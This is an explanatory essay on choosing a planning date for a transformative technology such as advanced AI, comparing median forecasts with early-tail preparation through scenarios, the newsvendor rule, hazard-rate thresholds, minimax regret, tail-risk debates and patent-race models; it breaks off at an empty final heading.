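# Planning for the early arrival of a transformative technology: preparation by scenario and prediction by median forecast

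## Forecasts, scenarios and planning dates

Some technologies would change the world so much that governments and companies have reason to prepare before anyone has built them. The atomic bomb was such a technology in 1939. Today, a quantum computer that could break current encryption is another, and so, by many accounts, is an artificial intelligence that could do most human work. In each case, planners do not know the arrival date, which is when the technology first works well enough to have the effects they are planning for. The usual response is to ask experts for a best estimate and plan for that date. The alternative is to plan for a much earlier date, when arrival is plausible but not likely, and accept that preparations will probably be finished too soon.

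Arguments about planning for a transformative technology tend to confuse when it will probably arrive, when it could arrive, and when one should be ready for it. Evidence about the technology helps answer the first two questions. The third is a decision that depends on those answers, but also on how long preparation takes and how much harm would come from being ready too late or too early. Two people who agree entirely about the forecast can therefore reasonably choose different dates to be ready.

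The first two questions are easy to confuse. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, gives an example about AI. Some people stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, while others stress that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true on Ord's own forecast, although they sound like a disagreement. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that he counts forecasting "could" instead of "will" among fourteen common mistakes.

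### The shape of an arrival forecast

Planners can answer both questions from a forecast distribution, but not from a single date, because a distribution divides 100% of the probability among the possible arrival dates and "never". The running example from here on is an imaginary technology with a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 25% within 10, 50% within 20 and 80% within 40. The remaining 20% covers arrival after year 40 or no arrival at all. Preparation has a lead time of 8 years, meaning that it gives protection 8 years after it starts.

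The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, here year 20. The early tail is the part of the distribution well before the median, for instance its first 10%, here the first 5 years. The mode is the single most likely year. The probability of arrival accumulates at 2 percentage points a year in the first 5 years, 3 a year in the next 5, 2.5 a year in the following decade and 1.5 a year after that, so the mode falls between years 5 and 10. But the chance that the technology has arrived by the end of year 10 is only 25%. Someone who asks for the most likely year should get an answer at least a decade earlier than someone who asks by when the technology will probably be here.

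Real forecasts show the same pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for his short AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect), has published his distribution for AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In Forethought's reproduction of it, the mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030. The middle 80% of his distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, so the early end is 3 years before the median and the late end is more than 20 years after it. Ord's range for AI with civilisation-wide effects runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038.

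The right side is long partly because a technology that has not arrived yet cannot arrive before today, while no date limits how late it can arrive. In addition, even a constant hazard rate produces a long right side. The hazard rate is the chance of arrival in the coming year, given that the technology has not arrived yet. If it stays at 3.4%, half of the probability falls in the first 20 years, half of the remainder in the next 20, and half of what is then left in the 20 after that. In the running example, the right side is long even though the hazard rate rises, from about 2% a year at the start to about 4.5% a year between years 20 and 40.

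Delays also lengthen the late tail of a forecast, because a stage of a project can overrun by any amount but cannot take less than no time. A reader commenting on *Broad Timelines* gave the example of a project whose steps add up to four months but which may deserve an estimate of six, because something unforeseen will probably go wrong. The forecaster may also be unsure whether the present method works. Arrival may be near if it does, but otherwise it depends on an idea that nobody has had, and there is little basis for estimating how long that will take. These reasons are weaker when the remaining work is routine construction, and a narrow, fairly symmetrical distribution can then be sensible.

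### Being ready at the median

The planning date is the date by which a planner aims to be ready. It can differ from the date on which the planner expects the technology to arrive. If the median forecast is year 20 and the planner chooses that as the planning date, there is by definition a 50% chance that the technology will arrive before then.

With a lead time of 8 years, the work has to begin by year 12. Linear interpolation between the forecast's stated points gives a 30% chance that the technology arrives before the work starts, and a further 20% chance that it arrives while the work is under way. Other planning dates compare as follows.

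| Planning date | Latest start | Chance that arrival comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | Today | About 19% |
| Year 10 | Year 2 | 25% |
| Year 20 | Year 12 | 50% |
| Year 40 | Year 32 | 80% |

Year 5 is missing because the work would have had to begin three years ago to be finished by then. Even a planner who takes the early tail very seriously and starts today has nearly a one in five chance of being late. Only a shorter lead time, or partial protection that works sooner, would reduce that chance.

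Another problem with waiting for the median is that it moves. Suppose 5 years pass with no arrival and no other news. The 10% probability assigned to those years is eliminated, the remaining probabilities scale up to total 100%, and the new median is about 18 years away. After 10 such years it is still about 18 years away, and after 20 it is about 17. A planner who waits to begin until the median is 8 years away would not start during those 20 years, even though the original forecast gave a 50% chance of arrival within them.

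Forecasts can change abruptly. Forethought recounts that on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year window. If preparation takes 8 years, it can seem to need no hurry at the start of such a window, even though there will be too little time to finish it by the end.

The median can still be a reasonable planning date if preparing late does little harm, even though preparations will be late half the time. How far the date should move from the median depends on how the harm from preparing too late compares with the harm from preparing too early.

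### Predictions and scenarios

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, with a probability stated or implied. "A 50% chance within 20 years" is a prediction, and so is "it will be here by 2040", which implies a high probability without stating it. A scenario is a consistent account of what could happen, used to test plans and not presented as the most likely outcome. An account of the imaginary technology arriving in year 4, with half the preparations made and two rival states claiming to own it, might be an excellent scenario even though it would almost certainly be wrong as a prediction.

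Professional scenario planners have mostly kept to this distinction. For *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) gathered 405 statements of what a scenario is, kept the 77 that amounted to definitions, and counted the words. "Possible" and "plausible" are both among the four most common terms, while neither "probable" nor "likely" is among the top 26. Their sample favors this result, because they drew mainly on a school of planning that prizes plausibility, while other schools work from probable or preferred futures. Their definition is still useful. It describes a scenario as a story about the future that is shaped by forces outside the planner's control, is internally plausible, and belongs to a set of stories that differ in ways that matter.

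The practice of writing scenarios began with Herman Kahn, who joined the RAND Corporation, the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947. He studied nuclear war between great powers. Nobody had ever fought one, so generals had no experience to offer him, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. Kahn instead wrote hypothetical sequences of events. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), he laid out different paths to a war with the Soviet Union and so persuaded the Air Force that the outcome was not fixed, and that some outcomes were much better than others. He took the word "scenario" from theatre and film, and by one account that Spaniol and Rowland cite, he liked it because it emphasized storytelling over forecasting.

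The Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded in 1961, explained the purpose of scenarios in *The Use of Scenarios*. They give analysts artificial case histories where real cases are scarce. They also force people to work through details they would skip in an abstract discussion, and to find the points where a decision would change the course of events. The text warns planners against considering only the most probable situations, on the grounds that history keeps producing sequences that most observers would have found implausible.

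Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where he used it to change what managers took for granted. In *Scenarios* (1985), he recalls that his team presented a set of scenarios to Shell's top management in September 1972. In one family of these scenarios, oil supplies were interrupted at the same time as a price renegotiation due in 1975. The interruption came in the autumn of 1973. The planners had the event right but placed it about two years too late, a dangerous error because it left less time to prepare.

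By 1973, Shell's scenario team had stopped relying on the date. It treated the disruption as certain and its timing as unknown, and had managers work through an oil shock before, during and after a downturn in the business cycle. The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late. These delays matched the time that an oil installation typically needed to come into service and to pay for itself. The team thought the phantom scenarios were illusions, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. A planner choosing an early planning date faces a very similar question.

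Wack ran the project whose success he describes, so his account may be biased in its favour. He does acknowledge one failure. After the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had heard.

The Shell example also complicates the distinction between scenario and prediction. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning in Shell's style was never really about predicting the future. Yet Wack calls the disruption inevitable, which is a strong prediction, though he declined to predict its date. Planners in the running example can be less certain, since they must allow for the possibility that the event never happens.

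Practitioners still argue over whether scenarios should carry probabilities. Millett explains that Wack refused to assign them because numbers would make his scenarios look like the forecasts he wanted to replace. Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, thinks that without probabilities executives drift towards whichever scenario suits their wishes, and that assigning them makes executives defend their choice. Millett's position is the stronger one for choosing a planning date. A scenario in which the technology arrives in year 6 can show that a plan would fail, but deciding whether to budget heavily for that date requires at least a rough probability.

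Putting a date on a scenario also invites people to read it as a prediction. Some authors choose an early date deliberately, as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology did in 2007 for *Nano Tomorrows*. The date in *AI 2027*, a widely read story of runaway AI progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, was more accidental. One of its authors explained in the comments on *Broad Timelines* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. When he later moved it to 2028, the draft was nearly finished, and rewriting it would have been a lot of work. Other readers still thought a later year would have been more prudent. Many news outlets had reported the story as a sharp prediction.

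### The claim and the worries about it

This section examines the claim that people should time their preparation for a world-changing technology to a plausible early date, even an unlikely one, rather than to the median forecast. People who do this are hedging, which means they put more effort into preparing for an outcome than its probability alone would justify, to limit the loss if it happens.

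Defenders of planning for early arrival usually begin by arguing that being unready when the technology arrives would be much worse than being ready too soon. If the first would be a catastrophe and the second would waste a few years of salaries, a modest chance of early arrival can justify a lot of preparation.

They add that the first state, company or group to have the technology may gain an advantage that nobody can undo. Ord makes this argument about AI systems that speed up AI research. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, a laboratory one year behind stays about one year behind while progress is steady, but if progress accelerates sharply, the leader could end up many effective years ahead. Those who planned for the median forecast would then have no chance to catch up.

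The third supporting argument is a comparison with earthquakes. People who live near a fault strengthen their buildings without knowing when an earthquake will come. Wack used a similar comparison for shocks to the oil supply. He wrote that the weather in the Philippines is usually mild, but typhoons are frequent enough that a builder makes the roof strong and is unsure only of when the next one will hit.

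Planning for an early date raises three worries. The simplest is waste. In the running example, the technology has a 50% chance of not arriving for at least 20 years, and some of what planners build for an early date will have decayed or become irrelevant by the time anyone needs it. The second is lost credibility, because a planning date that passes without the event looks like a false alarm. Forethought observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining. The most serious worry is that a state visibly preparing for early arrival may convince its rivals that the technology is close, and so provoke the race it feared.

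## How unequal costs move the planning date

A rule from inventory theory gives a planning date based on a forecast and the costs of being too late and too early. A variant covers cases in which the whole loss occurs at once.

### The newsvendor rule

Suppose a planner has to fix the planning date today and keep to it. Let c_o be the cost of each year of staying ready before the technology arrives. It includes salaries, maintenance, replacement of old equipment, and the interest the planner would save by spending any one-off building money a year later. Let c_u be the loss from each year the technology exists while the planner is still unready.

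Now consider moving the planning date back by one year, from year t to year t + 1. If the technology has not arrived, the planner saves c_o. If it has, the planner spends another year unprotected and loses c_u. Write F(t) for the cumulative probability that the technology has arrived by year t. The expected saving from the delay is c_o × (1 − F(t)), and the expected loss is c_u × F(t). When t is small, arrival by then is unlikely and delay pays. As t grows, the saving shrinks and the loss grows until they are equal:

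c_o × (1 − F(t)) = c_u × F(t)

Rearranging gives the best planning date:

F(t) = c_o / (c_o + c_u)

The left side is the chance that the technology arrives before the planner is ready. The planner should accept a chance of being late equal to c_o divided by the sum of the two costs. If the costs are equal, that chance is one half and the best planning date is the median. If being unready costs more, the best date is earlier.

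Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare applies it to Christmas ornaments. A shop buys each ornament for $55, sells it for $80 before Christmas and marks it down to $40 afterwards, so ordering one too many costs $15 and ordering one too few costs $25. The shop should keep adding to the order until the chance of selling the next ornament before Christmas falls below 15 / (15 + 25), or 37.5%. By the note's estimates, a seventh ornament has a 55% chance of selling and an eighth has 25%, so the shop should order seven. In planning for a technology, running out of stock corresponds to being ready too late, and a larger order corresponds to an earlier planning date.

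Arrow, Harris and Marschak derived the rule in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951) as part of a more general model, which they intended for more than shops. They mentioned hospitals and government agencies, and thought an inventory could include reserves of manpower and stand-by devices. They also noted that the penalty for running out can be very high, and gave the example of Richard III offering his kingdom for a horse.

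Some earlier writers had set stock levels by choosing an acceptable chance of running out, without discussing costs. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that anyone who chooses such a chance has implicitly put a value on the damage from running out. Similarly, under the newsvendor rule, planning for the median is sensible only if a year of being unready costs about as much as a year of being ready too soon, and few people who plan by the median would defend that claim.

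The rule assumes that every unready year costs the same and that preparation does not affect when the technology arrives. If rivals respond to the preparations by speeding up their own work, F changes and the planner has to redo the calculation.

### The running example with three cost ratios

The table applies the rule to the running example, with its lead time of 8 years, for three ratios of c_u to c_o.

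| Cost of an unready year to a year of early readiness | Accepted chance of being late | Planning date | Start of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | Year 20 | Year 12 |
| 3:1 | 25% | Year 10 | Year 2 |
| 9:1 | 10% | Year 5 | Three years ago |

At 9:1, the best remaining choice is to start today and accept the 19% chance that the technology arrives before year 8. The same is true at any ratio of about 4.3:1 or higher. Two officials who disagree about whether being unready would be 9 or 900 times as costly as being early therefore don't need to resolve that before work begins, although they might still disagree about how much to spend on shortening the lead time.

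Suppose instead that the planner is unsure which ratio is right. The next table gives the penalty for choosing each date, compared with the best date still achievable, in units of the cost of one year of early readiness.

| True ratio | Ready in year 8 | Ready in year 10 | Ready in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3:1 | 0.2 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 9:1 | 0 | 2.4 | 29.9 |

Starting today when the costs are actually equal wastes less than four years' worth of readiness on average, while planning for the median when the ratio is 9:1 wastes about thirty. Unless the planner is fairly confident that the costs are close to equal, it is safer to err on the early side. In experiments, people often fail to follow the newsvendor rule even on much simpler problems.

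### Forecasts that are wrong on purpose

Classical prediction theory assumes that the cost of an error grows with its square and is the same whether the forecast is too high or too low. Granger (1969), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, objected that costs in economics and management are often not symmetric, and suggested adding a constant bias to the forecast to allow for this. If the cost rises in proportion to the error, but more steeply on one side, the best forecast is a quantile, a value with a fixed probability below it. The newsvendor rule picks the same quantile.

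The right amount of bias also depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, a 1997 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, shows that this amount generally changes over time. In the running example, suppose new evidence moves the 10% point from year 5 to year 12 but leaves the median at year 20. Someone who followed only the median would see no change, but with costs at 9:1, the planning date moves to year 12 and work can wait until year 4.

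It seems better to bias the planning date than the published forecast. A ministry and a small company may face very different costs, and each can take its own quantile from an honest distribution. If the forecaster has already made the date earlier to be safe, neither organization can tell how much of the date reflects evidence rather than caution, and both may add more caution of their own.

### When the whole loss comes at once

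The newsvendor rule fits harms that build up for as long as the planner is unready. But some losses happen as soon as the technology arrives, and later preparation can't undo them. If a rival gains lasting control of a market or territory on the day the technology first works, everyone else loses about as much by being one year late as by being ten years late.

Call this single loss L. Take any year that begins with no arrival so far. Being ready for that year costs c_o, while being unready risks L with a probability equal to the hazard rate, h. Readiness is worth paying for if

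h × L > c_o, or equivalently h > c_o / L

The planner should therefore be ready once the hazard rate exceeds c_o / L. If L is 100 times the yearly cost of readiness, the threshold is 1% a year. In the running example, the hazard rate averages about 2.1% a year over the first 5 years, 3.6% over the next 5, 4.0% between years 10 and 20, and 4.5% between years 20 and 40. The rate is above the threshold from the start, so the planner should already be ready but can start preparing no earlier than now.

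These hazard rates differ by no more than a factor of about two, so the decision is close to all or nothing. If readiness took no time to build, a loss of more than about 48 times the yearly cost would justify being ready today, while a loss of less than about 22 times would not justify it at any point in the 40 years. If readiness takes 8 years to build, the relevant hazard rate is the one in year 8, about 3.6%, because that is when the work could first be finished. The planner should then start today if the loss is more than about 28 times the yearly cost.

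The chance of arrival before year 8 does not affect this calculation. A planner who cannot be ready before then suffers the loss in the 19% of cases where the technology arrives earlier, whatever the planner decides. The reason to start today is the risk of arrival in year 8 or later. A chance of arrival in year 3 is a reason to look for emergency measures that work within 3 years, not to start an 8-year programme.

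The hazard-rate rule gives a single planning date only if the hazard rate rises over time, or at least crosses the threshold once and stays above it. If the hazard rate is constant, readiness is worth having either immediately or never. The hazard rate may also fall, for example if the present research method will succeed soon or not at all. The danger is then highest in the next few years, so the planner should be ready early and stand down later. Because the rate starts above the threshold, a planner who waited for it to reach the threshold would prepare just as the danger passed.

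Arrow and colleagues found that when the penalty for running out of stock is a fixed sum, two stock levels can satisfy their equation but only one of them is best. A planner who looks only for the date at which h equals c_o / L can likewise find the worst date instead of the best. Building readiness, dismantling it and building it again is also expensive, so if the hazard rate goes up and down, the planner should add up costs over the whole period and not decide year by year.

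### The value of waiting

Both rules leave out the possibility of learning more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop land when the development cannot be undone and better information about its value will come later. It shows that leaving the land undeveloped has extra value because it preserves the choice. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) makes the corresponding argument about companies. A company that builds a factory today gives up the option of waiting for news, so it should require more than a barely positive expected profit.

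Irreversibility can count against early preparation or in favour of it. Money spent on a defence against a technology that never comes is gone, while a planner who waits may learn that the defence is unnecessary. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, describes both kinds of irreversibility for global warming. Greenhouse gases may build up irreversibly and prove hugely expensive, but massive investment in clean technology may also turn out to be partly unnecessary.

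Suppose that a research result due in 2 years will settle whether the technology can arrive within 40 years, and that, as in the running example, the forecast gives a 20% chance that the answer is no. A planner who starts today can stop when the answer comes, so waiting for it saves only the unrecoverable spending of the first 2 years, and only in that 20% of cases. Waiting also moves readiness from year 8 to year 10. With costs at 9:1, the expected cost of that delay equals the cost of 2.8 years of early readiness. For waiting to be the better choice, the first 2 years of work would have to waste more than the cost of 14 years of early readiness. At 3:1, the threshold is only 0.8 years' worth. The value of waiting is therefore a serious objection when the costs are moderately unequal and a weak one when they are very unequal.

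The newsvendor dates above assume that the planner fixes a date and ignores everything that happens afterwards. A real planner would start work as soon as the technology arrived, if not before, and so would be late for at most 8 years. Such a planner should begin once the chance of arrival in the next 8 years, given none so far, reaches c_o / (c_o + c_u). At 3:1 this happens in year 5, rather than in year 2 as under the fixed plan. At 1:1 it does not happen before year 32, the last year for which the forecast allows the calculation, so the best plan may be to do nothing until the technology arrives. At 9:1 the planner should still start today, because the chance is already 19% and the threshold is only 10%.

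This correction helps the sceptics, but only if the planner sees the technology arrive. If the first mover (the first state, company or group to have the technology) can keep it secret, others can remain unready for years without knowing it has arrived. The correction also doesn't help against a single loss, since noticing the loss does not reverse it.

A planner who waits for a warning sign will be ready late if preparation takes longer than the warning time. If a reliable sign comes 3 years before arrival and preparation takes 8 years, the planner will always be 5 years late. At 9:1, being 5 years late is as bad as being ready 45 years early. Over the 40 years of the forecast, waiting for the sign then has an expected loss equal to about 37 years of early readiness, compared with about 21 for starting today. At 3:1, waiting is the better policy even though the planner is always late, because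 its expected loss is about 12 years, compared with about 17 for starting today.

*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) leaves open whether people can learn enough about climate change, quickly enough, to correct their course, given the very long lags in the climate system. Technology planners can sometimes shorten the lag they face. If they pay now for the slow parts of the work, such as design, testing and training, and leave only 3 years of work for later, they can wait for a 3-year warning before doing the rest.

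### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

If the experts disagree so much that no single distribution of arrival dates seems believable, one alternative is minimax regret, which uses no probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the best plan for the arrival date that actually occurs. The planner works out the largest regret that each plan could produce and chooses the plan for which it is smallest.

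In the running example, suppose everyone agrees only that the technology will arrive within 40 years. If costs are 9:1 and no one can be ready before year 8, the regrets are as follows, again in years of early readiness.

| Planning date | Arrival by year 8 | Arrival in year 20 | Arrival in year 40 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 0 | 12 | 32 | 32 |
| Year 11 | 27 | 9 | 29 | 29 |
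| Year 20 | 108 | 0 | 20 | 108 |
| Year 40 | 288 | 180 | 0 | 288 |

Maximum regret is lowest if readiness comes at about year 11, which means starting in year 3. This is well before the middle of the range, although the planner has made no assumption about likelihood. If the harm is a single loss equivalent to 100 years of readiness, the method favours starting today, because readiness in year 8 has a maximum regret of 32, while any later date could bring a regret of nearly 100.

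But the date that minimax regret recommends depends on the range of arrival dates the planner allows. If the latest possible arrival moves from year 40 to year 100, the best date for the 9:1 case moves from year 11 to year 17, even if nobody thinks year 100 is likely. If the technology might never arrive and the planner would pay for readiness forever, the possible regret from starting has no limit. Planners who use minimax regret in effect argue about which extreme cases to include instead of about probabilities, and that is no easier to settle. In this example, minimax regret gives the same date as the newsvendor rule would if arrival were equally likely at any time from year 8 to year 40.

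Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes took a different approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003), a book about planning under what they call deep uncertainty. In robust decision making, analysts use computers to test several plans against a very large number of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which each plan fails, revise the plans to fix those failures, and test them again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any. The analysts consider probabilities at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be to make another plan preferable.

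For the imaginary technology, analysts might vary the arrival date, the lead time, the cost ratio and the length of warning. They would find that planning to be ready at the median date fails badly whenever arrival is early. They might then test a staged plan that does 5 of the 8 years of work now, keeps the result up to date for a fifth of the full yearly cost, and finishes the other 3 years when a sign appears. With a 3-year warning and arrival in year 40, this plan costs 7 years' worth of full readiness, compared with 32 for being ready in year 8. With no warning and a cost ratio of 9:1, the staged plan costs 34.

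The staged plan is weak only if the warning fails, so the useful next step is to study whether the warning would come, and perhaps to pay for better monitoring. The analysts can also simplify the dispute about probabilities. If the technology could arrive only in year 8 or year 40, being ready in year 8 would be better than being ready in year 20 as long as the early date had a probability above 10%. Experts who put that probability at 15% and at 60% should therefore support the same choice between those two plans.

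Robust decision making is more useful here because planners can use it to change the options, while minimax regret only helps them choose from a list. But with robust decision making, planners have to decide which futures to test and what counts as failure, and those decisions can hide the same disagreements. With either method, they still have to estimate roughly how bad it would be to be unready.

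### Very small probabilities

The hazard-rate rule becomes hard to accept when L is very large, because the threshold c_o / L shrinks towards zero as L grows. If the loss is large enough, the rule requires readiness today for a technology that almost certainly will not arrive this century, and if the loss is infinite, it requires readiness for any nonzero chance of arrival.

Economists have debated a very similar problem about climate catastrophe. Weitzman proved what he called a dismal theorem: under certain assumptions, there is no limit to how much a society should give up today to have one more unit of consumption for certain in the future. He assumed that people value an extra unit more as they become poorer, and that they must learn how variable the future is from a limited number of observations, which include few or no extreme disasters. The remaining uncertainty gives the distribution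 a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. In his model, the value of an extra unit rises faster than this probability falls, so its expected value is infinite.

Weitzman made the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, derived from the value society places on its own survival. The result depends heavily on that value. If it is 1,000 times yearly consumption, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is 100 times yearly consumption, society should be willing to give up about a third. Nobody knows which value is better, and that uncertainty is a large part of Weitzman's argument. He thinks it is arbitrary to discard probabilities below some cutoff, or to set them to zero because they are small and imprecise.

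William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. A year later, Nordhaus (2010) developed the objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, using the example of an asteroid that might destroy the Earth but could be deflected for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, without a floor, society should pay however small the probability is, even if it has a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

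He also shows that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value infinite. In his simplified version, that happens only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. To see how fat real tails are, he examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. On his reading of these data, the theorem would hold only with a coefficient of risk aversion of at least 4, whereas Weitzman uses 2 as a plausible value. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the dispute is about disasters that people would not survive, and no country in the sample suffered anything like the end of civilisation.

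In his reply to the 2009 criticism, Weitzman said he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to their mathematical form. He also observed that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If that function gives absurd answers at the extremes, Nordhaus's results also depend on a questionable choice.

Nordhaus offers a practical test that works well for planning dates. Officials could write a building code for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the code soon stops changing, the extreme cases do not control the decision, but if it never stops changing, there is no best code. He adds that extreme cases make no difference to policy if no policy could prevent them.

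The running example passes this test. The hazard rate starts at about 2.1% a year, above the 1% that Nordhaus uses for ordinary building codes. A loss worth 28 years of readiness is enough to justify starting, and making the loss a million times larger would not move the planning date earlier than year 8. The argument for early preparation depends on an infinite loss or a tiny probability only when someone extends it to technologies that have almost no chance of arriving.

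Philosophers call the abuse of such reasoning Pascal's mugging, a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, published in *Analysis* in 2009, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. A lobbyist for a speculative defence programme could do the same by describing a worse disaster each time someone questioned how likely the disaster was.

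The charge is fair if the argument rests entirely on the size of the loss and nobody can explain where the probability came from, but much less fair if the probability is a few per cent a year and independent forecasters give similar figures. No sharp boundary separates these cases. Weitzman is right that people usually call a probability "too small to count" because it is convenient, not because they have shown it to be so. But a planner who sets no cutoff can be persuaded to prepare for any outcome, however unlikely, if the claimed loss is large enough.

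### Many unlikely technologies, one budget

A government faces more than one unlikely danger. Weitzman lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation as possible rivals to climate change, and admits that he ranks climate change first on little more than intuition. He does give some reasons. For example, the probability of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is very low, and astronomers know it fairly well. He puts the chance of a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries at roughly 10,000 times the chance of a large impact.

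Assessing each danger separately can produce demands that no society could meet. With the higher value of survival, Weitzman's formula would justify giving up 83% of consumption to avoid a catastrophe with a 0.5% chance. For two independent catastrophes of this kind, the total would be 166% if society assessed them separately but about 91% if it assessed them together. The second figure is still extraordinarily high, but a society could pay it. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever departments funded by the same treasury each apply the hazard-rate rule to their own technology.

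A planner with a limited budget should rank the programmes that pass the threshold by the expected loss each prevents per unit spent. In the running example, with a loss of 100 times the yearly cost and a hazard rate of 2.1%, a year of readiness prevents an expected loss of 2.1 times its cost. Suppose another technology has a hazard rate of only 0.01%, but its advocates claim a loss of 50,000 times the yearly cost. If they are right, a year of readiness for it prevents an expected loss of 5 times its cost, and its programme ranks first. If they have overstated the loss by a factor of ten, the figure falls to 0.5 and the programme is not worth funding.

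A ranking like this favours programmes with the largest claimed losses, and the size of the loss is the hardest number to check. Planners can guard against this by checking whether a programme would still be worth its cost if the loss were ten times smaller, and by favouring measures that help against several dangers. The running example fails the first check, since a loss of 10 times the yearly cost would require a hazard rate of 10%. Early readiness is justified in that example only if planners can defend a loss of at least 28 times the yearly cost.

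## First-mover advantage and races

The calculations so far take the forecast as given, regardless of who builds the technology. If several projects compete to build it, it arrives when the fastest one succeeds. The other competitors may get little warning, and the winner may quickly pull too far ahead to catch. Each of these possibilities is a reason to give more weight to the early tail of the forecast. But a planner who prepares for a rival's success by joining the race may make early arrival more likely.

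### The fastest of several projects

Economists study such contests with models of patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to succeed takes the prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) gave each firm a constant hazard rate that depends on its spending. If the projects are independent, the hazard rate of the first success is the sum of the firms' rates.

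If a single project has a hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance that it has not succeeded after t years is e^(−0.02t), which falls to one half after about 35 years. With five such projects, the chance that none has succeeded is e^(−0.10t), which falls to one half after about 7 years. The chance of arrival within 5 years rises from 9.5% to 39%, although each project's hazard rate is unchanged.

The gain is smaller if firms respond to competition by spending less. If the hazard rate of each of the five projects fell to 1.5%, for example, the median wait would be about 9 years. In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but the first success still comes sooner. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can make innovation faster than is best for society.

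The assumption that the projects are independent is more doubtful. Suppose all five rely on the same approach, which has a one in four chance of working, and each project still has a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 5 years. The chance that at least one succeeds in that time is then about 23%, compared with 39% if the projects were independent, and it can never exceed 25%, however long they keep trying. If the projects were so alike that they all succeeded or failed together, the chance within 5 years would be 9.5%, the same as for a single project.

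Economic theory does not settle how alike rival projects will be. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) cites models in which more competition leads firms to try more varied approaches and duplicate less work. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that firms in a competitive market may take too little risk in their research. A planner should therefore count the separate approaches being tried as well as the laboratories.

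Some of those laboratories may also give up. In Loury's model no firm can fall behind, because past research doesn't affect a firm's current chance of success. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues let firms accumulate knowledge, so one can fall behind another. In one version, firms that are level usually work at the fastest and most expensive pace, but a firm two steps behind drops out and the leader slows down to save money. Five projects with one clear leader may therefore soon become a single, slower project. This applies less well to governments, which may stay in a race at a loss if they think their security depends on it.

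The calculation does not apply to a forecast that already covers every project. The running example gives a 10% chance that the technology arrives within 5 years, whoever builds it. Someone who mistook this for the forecast for one project among five would raise the 10% to 41% and move the median from year 20 to about year 6. A company makes the opposite mistake when it treats its estimate of when its own project will succeed as the date the technology will arrive.

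### Secrecy and warning time

Competing developers have a reason to hide their progress. For a 1985 paper, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly technological information leaked. Rivals generally learned about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, and how a new product or process worked in detail within about a year.

If a rival needs 3 years to get from the decision to a working technology, and outsiders learn of the decision 18 months late, they have only 18 months of warning. A planner who waited for that news before starting the last 3 years of preparation would finish 18 months after the technology arrived.

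Mansfield's figures describe ordinary companies. A government can classify its work, but how much it can hide depends on the technology. Treder (2005) argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that nuclear weapons programmes are easier for other countries to track than weapons programmes based on molecular manufacturing would be, because nuclear weapons need such large research and industrial efforts. Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products molecule by molecule.

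Secrecy can also prolong a race. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm knows what its rival had done by the end of the previous period, but not what the rival is doing now. A firm one step behind can double its pace and catch up before the leader reacts, so staying in the race may be worthwhile. As the delay in information shrinks towards zero, any firm that is behind drops out.

A planner cannot assume that a rival working in secret is ahead, because secrecy can make rivals look more advanced than they are. It did so when Americans feared a German atomic bomb and later a missile gap with the Soviet Union.

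### When a lead lasts

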